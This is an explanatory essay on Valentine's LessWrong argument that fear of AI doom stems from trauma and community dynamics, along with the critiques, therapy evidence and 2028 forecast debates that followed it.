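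Another commenter warned that trauma work can continue without progress as easily as work on AI risk can. They said the belief "I'm traumatized and need to fix it before I can do anything" had paralysed them and several of their friends. Valentine accepted that general trauma work can turn into navel-gazing, but said that if a person targets the right pain, the addiction "basically doesn't stand a chance". He gave no evidence for such a high success rate. For comparison, the US National Institute on Drug Abuse estimates that 40 to 60 percent of people treated for drug addiction relapse.

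### Elizabeth's objection

Elizabeth, a commenter who already did most of what Valentine recommended, made the objection that is hardest to dismiss as a misunderstanding. She limited her contact with the subject to a healthy amount, kept clients outside the field to stay grounded, and was interested in trauma and body-based methods. When something felt bad, she treated that as enough reason to stop. She therefore only skimmed Valentine's essay, which made her feel awful, highly activated and helpless. She thought it repeated the message that had trapped people, that they couldn't trust themselves and must follow a rigid rule. She wrote that people get out of such a spiral by building trust in themselves.

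A commenter who took up her point compared this with learning mathematics. A friend of theirs tutors students who can see a simple, sensible method but drop it for a more advanced one that they half remember a teacher using. A student who has been humiliated for mistakes feels that it is dangerous to try a method and fail, so they copy an authority and never learn why anything works. Someone frightened about AI can lose trust in their own judgement in the same way, because there seems to be no room for error. They can then take Valentine to be telling them to believe his thoughts instead of their own. That may add to the unpleasant sensations in the body and make it harder to pay attention to them, which defeats the exercise.

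Valentine expected some of this. He wrote that he hesitated to tell readers they were projecting an inner hell, because he imagined it would alarm their bodies further, but he told them anyway. Elizabeth's reaction suggests that a frightened person should learn the exercise from someone who isn't also telling them that they are hallucinating, though it doesn't show that the exercise fails.

### Evidence on body-based therapy

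Researchers have tested Peter Levine's method, Somatic Experiencing, in a few trials. In the first randomised trial, published in 2017, Danny Brom and colleagues assigned 63 people with post-traumatic stress disorder to either 15 weekly sessions or a waiting list. The sessions reduced symptoms by roughly 0.9 to 1.3 standard deviations, a large effect. But a waiting list provides neither a sympathetic listener nor the expectation of getting better, so we can't tell from this trial how much the bodily technique contributed. Tonny Andersen and colleagues in Denmark ran a harder test, adding the method to ordinary care, including physiotherapy, for people with both back pain and post-traumatic symptoms. It reduced the post-traumatic symptoms in their first trial, of 91 patients, but added nothing in their second, of 114. Marie Kuhfuß and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in 2021 and found preliminary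 signs of benefit, though the studies varied in quality.

None of these patients had sought help about AI, and they worked with trained therapists rather than online videos. One of Valentine's readers suggested cognitive behavioural therapy, a better-tested alternative that teaches people to examine anxious thoughts and stop avoiding what they fear. Joseph Carpenter and colleagues (2018) pooled 41 placebo-controlled trials with 2,843 patients and found a moderate benefit for anxiety and related disorders. To treat panic, therapists often have patients deliberately bring on a racing heart or dizziness until the sensations stop frightening them. This is close to Valentine's exit but involves no theory about old pain.

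By 2026 fear of AI had become a common subject in therapy. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, who said that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, and that it also affected clients outside the technology industry. According to KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026), Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy, reported that one in four Americans felt anxious about AI. That figure may include people who are anxious about their jobs rather than about doom. Thriveworks therapists suggested journaling, challenging negative thoughts and focusing on human experiences. A therapist can challenge a fear of flying by helping a client see that a plane is unlikely to crash, but would have to take a position on AI to call the fear of doom exaggerated. Valentine's exercise avoids this difficulty because someone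 can feel their feet on the floor whatever the odds of doom are.

Other people have reached similar methods through meditation. *buddhist psychotechnology for withstanding apocalypse stress* describes reading an interview with Yudkowsky and feeling something like a cold hand grip the lower spine, a sensation familiar from earlier practice. The post is more modest than Valentine's, stating that it probably won't help most readers.

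### Yudkowsky's advice

In late 2025 Yudkowsky explained how he stays calm in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, which hardly mentions the body. He has three methods and expects almost nobody to be able to copy them. One is that he regards going mad as the world ends as a cliché, and as a writer he declines to play such a predictable character. Another is that he doesn't make the end of the world a story about himself, because his feelings about it matter very little to him by comparison.

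His third method is simply to decide to stay sane. He thinks people carry a rough picture of what they are about to do, and that this picture helps bring the action about. He can sometimes get out of bed by adding an image of himself getting up to his plans and letting it happen. In the same way, he refuses to include a future breakdown in his picture of himself. He thinks someone who keeps repeating that it would be only natural to go insane may be setting up that reaction. He doesn't extend this to all suffering, since touching a hot stove hurts whatever the person expects, and someone who is short of a neurotransmitter may need medication.

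Valentine could see this as one more way of not feeling the fear, and Yudkowsky could reply that someone who spends months tracing their dread to its source is making the end of the world about themselves. Both may be right about different people. Raymond Arnold, who had asked for the post, said it had helped him realise he could just choose not to be melodramatic. That advice will do little for the man who couldn't sleep after *The Precipice*, because he wasn't being dramatic and hadn't noticed he was afraid. Another reader objected that refusing to act crazy isn't enough, because people whose sense of meaning depends on the world outlasting them won't know what a sane life looks like once they no longer expect it to survive them.

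### How to test the claims

One reader proposed giving a research problem to two groups, one in "doom mode" and one sober, to see which makes more progress. A reviewer suggested comparing the stress of people in AI safety with their effectiveness, while noting that a correlation wouldn't show which caused which. Valentine welcomed the idea of testing but said both proposals would test the wrong claim. He thinks delusion makes people's work irrelevant at best to the real problem, not that stress makes them bad at research. He considers repeated bodily alarm one sign of delusion. The alarm is easy to measure through heart rate, blood pressure, pupil size or the skin's electrical conductance, which anyone can buy a meter to measure.

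The addiction mechanism is easier to test than he suggested. If strategising numbs a feeling, an anxious person's skin conductance should fall when they start to strategise about AI and rise when an experimenter makes them stop. If Llera and Newman are right about worry, skin conductance should instead rise as soon as the strategising starts. Researchers could also randomly assign frightened volunteers to Valentine's exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy or regular physical exercise, which one commenter recommended for breaking the cycle. After three months, standard mood questionnaires and a few questions about AI would show who felt better and whether their views had changed.

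Valentine admitted that he could not tell whether someone's work on AI helps the world on balance, even in retrospect, and thought that nobody else could either. For example, he said it was plausible, though unknown, that Yudkowsky's net effect had been to speed up AI while scaring people. But this uncertainty undercuts his claim that people who act from fear will make things worse. The reviewer suggested prediction markets with questions such as "Given I take a vacation, will AI kill everyone?" However, one person's vacation would hardly change the price, and people who correctly bet on yes would not be alive to collect.

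## The claim that a community keeps the fear going, and the quarrel over how it was made

Valentine's third claim is about LessWrong. When people act on their fear, he writes, other people's bodies "get alarmed in similar ways", and everyone finds it harder to calm down. He thinks memes make this worse on a larger scale. A meme here is an idea that spreads from mind to mind, and the ideas that spread best are the ones that last. If people pass on whatever frightens them most, a forum can mainly spread doom while its members believe they are working on the problem. His example is the collapse of FTX, but fraud is a simpler explanation for that.

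Valentine concluded that dealing with AI risk "isn't what LW is actually about". He allowed that the members' reasoning might be correct, but said it also kept the doomsday meme going. He thought the game lasts longest when the problem always seems just about solvable and the setbacks keep coming. He thought it also lasts because people don't name it, and when somebody tries, the others pick the attempt apart until everyone can go on ignoring the game.

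In Valentine's account, this can happen without anyone planning it. He saw Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post as a masterful move that made the game more exciting, and he admired how Yudkowsky "weaves terror and insight together". But he doubted that Yudkowsky had consciously intended the effect.

Some readers had seen something similar. One had friends who proclaimed the end of the world whenever a new AI model came out. This reader thought the friends were competing, because being more worried than the others showed that a person was smarter and quicker to spot a threat to the tribe. The claims grew until someone said the world would end next month. This account supports Valentine's description of the group but not his explanation, because people will compete for status without any buried pain.

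Elizabeth, who had found the essay upsetting, added that the people most scared of advanced AI also seemed to be the most scared of not developing it, which she thought should make people suspicious. Another commenter asked whether this was true, and suggested an innocent explanation if it was: people who expect AI to be extremely powerful have reason both to want it first and to dread it, as did anyone during the Second World War who expected nuclear weapons to decide the war.

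Valentine also argued in the comments that giving people collectively more "psychic breathing room" was the main hope for addressing the real problem. He thought this worth doing even if some potential Olympic athletes fell short as a result. A reader who found this his most general and surprising claim, and whose confidence in it varied between 20% and 80%, asked him to write out his reasons. On 31 December 2022 Valentine published the essay *Slack matters more than any outcome*, "slack" being the rationalists' word for spare time, money and attention.

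### All readers or some readers

The commenter gjm thought it very plausible that some people's terror of AI comes from pain that has nothing to do with AI, and would have welcomed a post that made this claim, gave reasons for it and offered ways to check it. But Valentine had written that anyone in terror of the end of the world must be living in an illusion.

Valentine conceded that he probably hadn't written the essay for most people on the site. This weakens his claim about the forum, though not his advice. If most members aren't playing the game, it can hardly be what LessWrong is about, unless a frightened minority sets the tone. That could happen if they write the most, but Valentine offered no evidence that they do. A commenter set up a poll under the essay to count the readers who recognised themselves in it, but the poll could only reach people who were still reading the thread.

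TekhneMakre, another commenter, pointed out that several things were happening on LessWrong at once, and that some people there were thinking usefully about AI risk without harming anyone. Even if a bad motive were common on the forum, it could still produce good work, just as doctors who compete for promotion can still cure their patients.

### "A million little manipulations"

The longest attack came from Duncan Sabien, who had rewritten CFAR's handbook. In a comment collected in *All of Duncan Sabien (Deactivated)'s Comments + Replies* on LessWrong, he accused Valentine of wrapping a good message in "a million little manipulations". Sabien agreed that many LessWrong readers needed to hear that panic might be running their lives, and that they might even need a shock to notice it.

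Sabien objected to sentences that, in his view, raised Valentine above his readers. Valentine opened by saying that it was rude to name the game, which presented him as brave for naming it. He said he respected people's right to keep playing, which implied that playing was all they were doing. By praising Yudkowsky's skill, he set himself up as a judge of it. He also told readers that a point might be too opaque for them "just yet", suggesting that anyone who disagreed would come round later. Sabien was tired of people who discover a mistake they have made for years and assume that everyone else is making it too. He compared them to colour-blind people who don't allow for colours they can't see.

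Valentine replied that he had been thinking about the comment since it appeared and was taking in what truth he could find in it, but he strongly disagreed with Sabien's account of his aims. He had some reason to, since Sabien was explaining the essay by its author's supposed wish for status, much as Valentine had explained other people's arguments by their supposed pain. Sabien's examples would be faults even if Valentine had meant them kindly, because a reader who feels belittled is less likely to check the argument. But the condescension doesn't make Valentine wrong about the forum. Only Sabien's point about colour blindness bears on the thesis, and it repeats gjm's briefer objection about "some" and "all".

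TekhneMakre called the writing "gaslighty". Gaslighting usually means manipulating people into doubting their own perceptions, but TekhneMakre used it for any attempt to disarm readers' critical responses so that they accept the writer's view. TekhneMakre accepted that an outsider may be tempted to push a better story past the defences of someone caught in a harmful one, but thought this left the person with one more belief they hadn't chosen. TekhneMakre thought the essay would have been less bad with a warning at the top saying who it was for and what it would try to do to them.

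Valentine answered that he had written an invitation to people who felt trapped, not a rigorous model, and that he "truly" did not care about this piece's shortcomings as an argument. He didn't need anyone to accept his frame, or way of seeing the matter, and thought people should learn to handle frames rather than demand protection from them. He conceded that a warning might have helped the wrong readers leave early. Valentine declined TekhneMakre's offer to point out the troubling sentences.

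The invitation defence covers the exercise, since a frightened reader can try feeling their feet on the floor without a rigorous model, but it doesn't cover Valentine's statement about what LessWrong is for. That statement was about thousands of people, most of whom hadn't asked for help, and they could reasonably expect him to argue for it.

### Disagreement as a symptom

Other critics complained that Valentine had left no way to disagree with him. One called the essay "blatantly manipulative bullshit" that a writer could adapt to attack anything people care about. Another compared its method to telling someone that their anger proves you right. Valentine did write that if readers needed an answer about the real AI problem, it was because of their addiction, although he then gave an answer.

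His remark that people pick apart any attempt to name the game raises the same problem for the claim about the group. Suppose LessWrong readers would pick apart a true account of the game nine times out of ten. They would probably do the same to a false account, since people go there to pick arguments apart. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, so a long, hostile thread under the essay is not evidence for or against the game.

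This objection applies to the thesis, but it rules out only one kind of evidence. If frightening ideas spread best, alarming posts should collect more votes and links than calm posts of similar quality. LessWrong displays its votes, so a researcher could ask people from outside the forum to rate a few hundred posts for alarm and quality, then compare the votes of alarming and calm posts of similar quality. If calm posts did just as well, Valentine would be wrong about how the fear spreads, regardless of how people felt when they heard his claim.

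### "Consider chilling out in 2028"

Valentine returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Consider chilling out in 2028*, which is much more careful, as several readers noticed. One thought he had taken the earlier criticism to heart, and another found the new post less annoying because he projected less of a story onto them.

Valentine now offered his psychological account as a supposition, and he wasn't sure that anything like it was happening. He supposed that many very smart people carry a pain from before they could speak, something like "Mommy wouldn't hold me", but from before they had any idea of a mother, or of objects that continue to exist out of sight. Such a pain would affect how the whole world seems to them. An infant with this pain cries to be held, and Valentine suggests that the adult cries by describing the world as horrifying. When others agree, the adult feels heard for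 a while but still not held, and so has to cry louder.

A friend of Valentine's had compared the result to a Shepard tone, a sound made of rising notes an octave apart. As the highest notes fade out, new ones fade in at the bottom, so the pitch seems to climb forever without getting any higher. Valentine thought talk about AI might work the same way, with disaster always seeming closer but never arriving. He expected people to say in 2028 that their forecasts had been slightly too early, but that the danger was now imminent.

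His criticism of strategy doesn't depend on any of this. For about two decades, he argued, the community had tried to frighten people into giving money, doing research or frightening others. Alarm is useful when people are trapped in a burning house, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, it only exhausts them. He had seen frightened people excuse deceit and call outsiders "NPCs", after the background characters in video games. He also suspected that some of the community's efforts had sped AI up, and thought CFAR's main contribution might have been helping inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI. Valentine thought the community needed a future to want, much as a toddler needs to be offered a colourful whisk when a parent takes away a toxic marker.

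One commenter replied that the house had been sinking a few decades ago but was now on fire. Another gave an example that supported Valentine's argument, describing an acquaintance at college who planned to work on alignment. The acquaintance had absorbed the idea that everyone must work at full speed or die, took on far too much and had a complete breakdown.

Valentine proposed something like a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a set level. He wanted the community to pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if January 2028 arrived and the situation felt "basically like it does today". He didn't ask anyone to stop before then. He admitted he couldn't define the condition precisely and hoped readers would help.

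### Whether 2028 is a useful test

Valentine had picked the date because of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that most people he knew with fairly early forecasts thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do more or less any mental work that people can. Valentine answered that he hadn't known this, because almost everything he heard was about the next few years.

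An uneventful 2028 would therefore show little. Suppose the chance of disaster before 2028 is 20% under a theory of doom and zero under the rival theory. If nothing happens, the odds of the doom theory should fall to 0.8 of what they were. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 44%, too small a drop to justify changing careers. Another commenter suggested waiting until 2032 or 2034, because spending on computing power can't keep growing at the present rate much beyond 2030. Valentine worried that waiting a decade might be part of what sustains the fear. Others asked why anyone should wait at all, since people can calm down now and keep working. One critic who had pressed Valentine on the date concluded that he no longer favoured the policy.

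Valentine's mistake about the forecasts is some of the best evidence for his claim about the group. Habryka agreed that very short forecasts got more than their share of attention, but thought this partly justified, because only a disaster that is close requires action now. Such attention can mislead newcomers. For example, if half of a group expects AGI in 5 years and half in 15, the average is 10. But if people repeat the short forecasts three times as often, the forecasts a newcomer hears will average 7.5 years. This distortion requires neither lying nor trauma. One reader replied to Habryka that such a bias is unlikely to be the right size by chance, so people should first correct for it and then decide how much extra weight near dates deserve.

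Another comment made a similar point about AGI timelines in general. When AGI will arrive matters for planning, but people's emotional interest in the question far exceeds its importance, so a community that discusses it out of proportion gives Valentine some support. The imbalance can also do practical damage. If every funder believes that AGI is likely within ten years, each may pay only for work that helps within that time, leaving a project that needs thirty years with no funding, even if the shared belief is correct.

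The trauma model had fewer defenders. One reader who agreed with much of the post found it too much like Bulverism, and another saw no reason to single out trauma even if the forecasts were distorted. A third said that building a superintelligence without reliable ways to shape its behaviour is dangerous whether or not the scientists who warn about it "were held as a baby". Another commenter was a counterexample, someone who felt grimmer and more traumatised than most people on the forum but expected AGI much later than they did.

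The comparison with a Shepard tone is harder to judge, because a pitch that really is rising sounds just like one for a while. When someone wrote that AGI was one clever insight away, Valentine recognised a kind of remark he had heard for as long as he had been in the community. Another reader answered that a person who said "two insights" in 2010 and "one insight" now might have been right both times, if the methods behind modern language models were the insight in between.

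Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, told Valentine that he had believed the date and hadn't chosen it to scare people. He now gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028. His forecast had moved back by about a year over the past year, which he found a relief. One year is too little to show the pattern Valentine feared, in which the date moves back a year every year and never gets closer, and Kokotajlo said his forecasts had not been moving back between 2020 and 2024.

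As of December 2026, Valentine's check is thirteen months away. AI is already far more capable than it was in June 2025, and people inside the companies have become more openly alarmed. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years building models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, 2026). The situation hardly feels as it did in mid-2025, which counts against one version of Valentine's condition. But he also described the condition as more evidence of "increasing direness than of actual manifest doom", and Coxon's resignation counts towards that version. People who want to use the check will have to choose between the two versions before January 2028.

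They should also be careful with the most famous precedent, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), which a commenter recommended. In it, Leon Festinger and colleagues described a flying-saucer group whose members sought converts more eagerly after their predicted flood didn't come. In 2025, Thomas Kelly argued from newly opened archives that the group had dissolved and stopped recruiting, and that the researchers knew it.

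### Other explanations of the fear

Nate Showell, commenting on the 2025 post, proposed a less painful motive than Valentine's. He suggested that believing the world is about to end lets people off paying overdue bills or washing the dishes. Another reader thought this could draw some individuals to AI safety but doubted that it explained the field. Showell's explanation fits badly with the people Salamon described, who worried that even a cup of cocoa was a waste of money.

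Other critics have used psychology to argue that the danger isn't real. In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski compared belief in superintelligence to a religion and argued that it feeds the grandiosity of people in technology. He thought a belief's effect on the people who hold it, and the company it puts them in, can be a good reason to avoid it. He also attacked the premises, citing for instance a college roommate who was intelligent but very lazy and had no ambition to improve himself.

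One of Valentine's commenters asked a similar question about the thousands of doomsday cults that had all been wrong. Valentine's parents had told him that when they were young, people warned that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. These failed predictions are a fair reason to distrust confident prophets, but they are weaker evidence about extinction than they seem, because nobody would be left to record a prediction of extinction that came true. Cults also rarely persuade the leading experts in the subject of their prophecies. Another reader thought such comparisons had lost much of their force since 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that called preventing extinction from AI a global priority.

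Unlike Cegłowski, Valentine grants that the risk may be real, which matters in a case like Coxon's. Hopkins, who counted 104 million views within a day, thought the important part was that Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Valentine could point out that the two men worked at the same company and may have alarmed each other, so their agreement counts for less than two independent opinions would. But Coxon also accused two companies of acting irresponsibly, and outsiders can examine the companies' safety tests and plans without knowing anything about his childhood.
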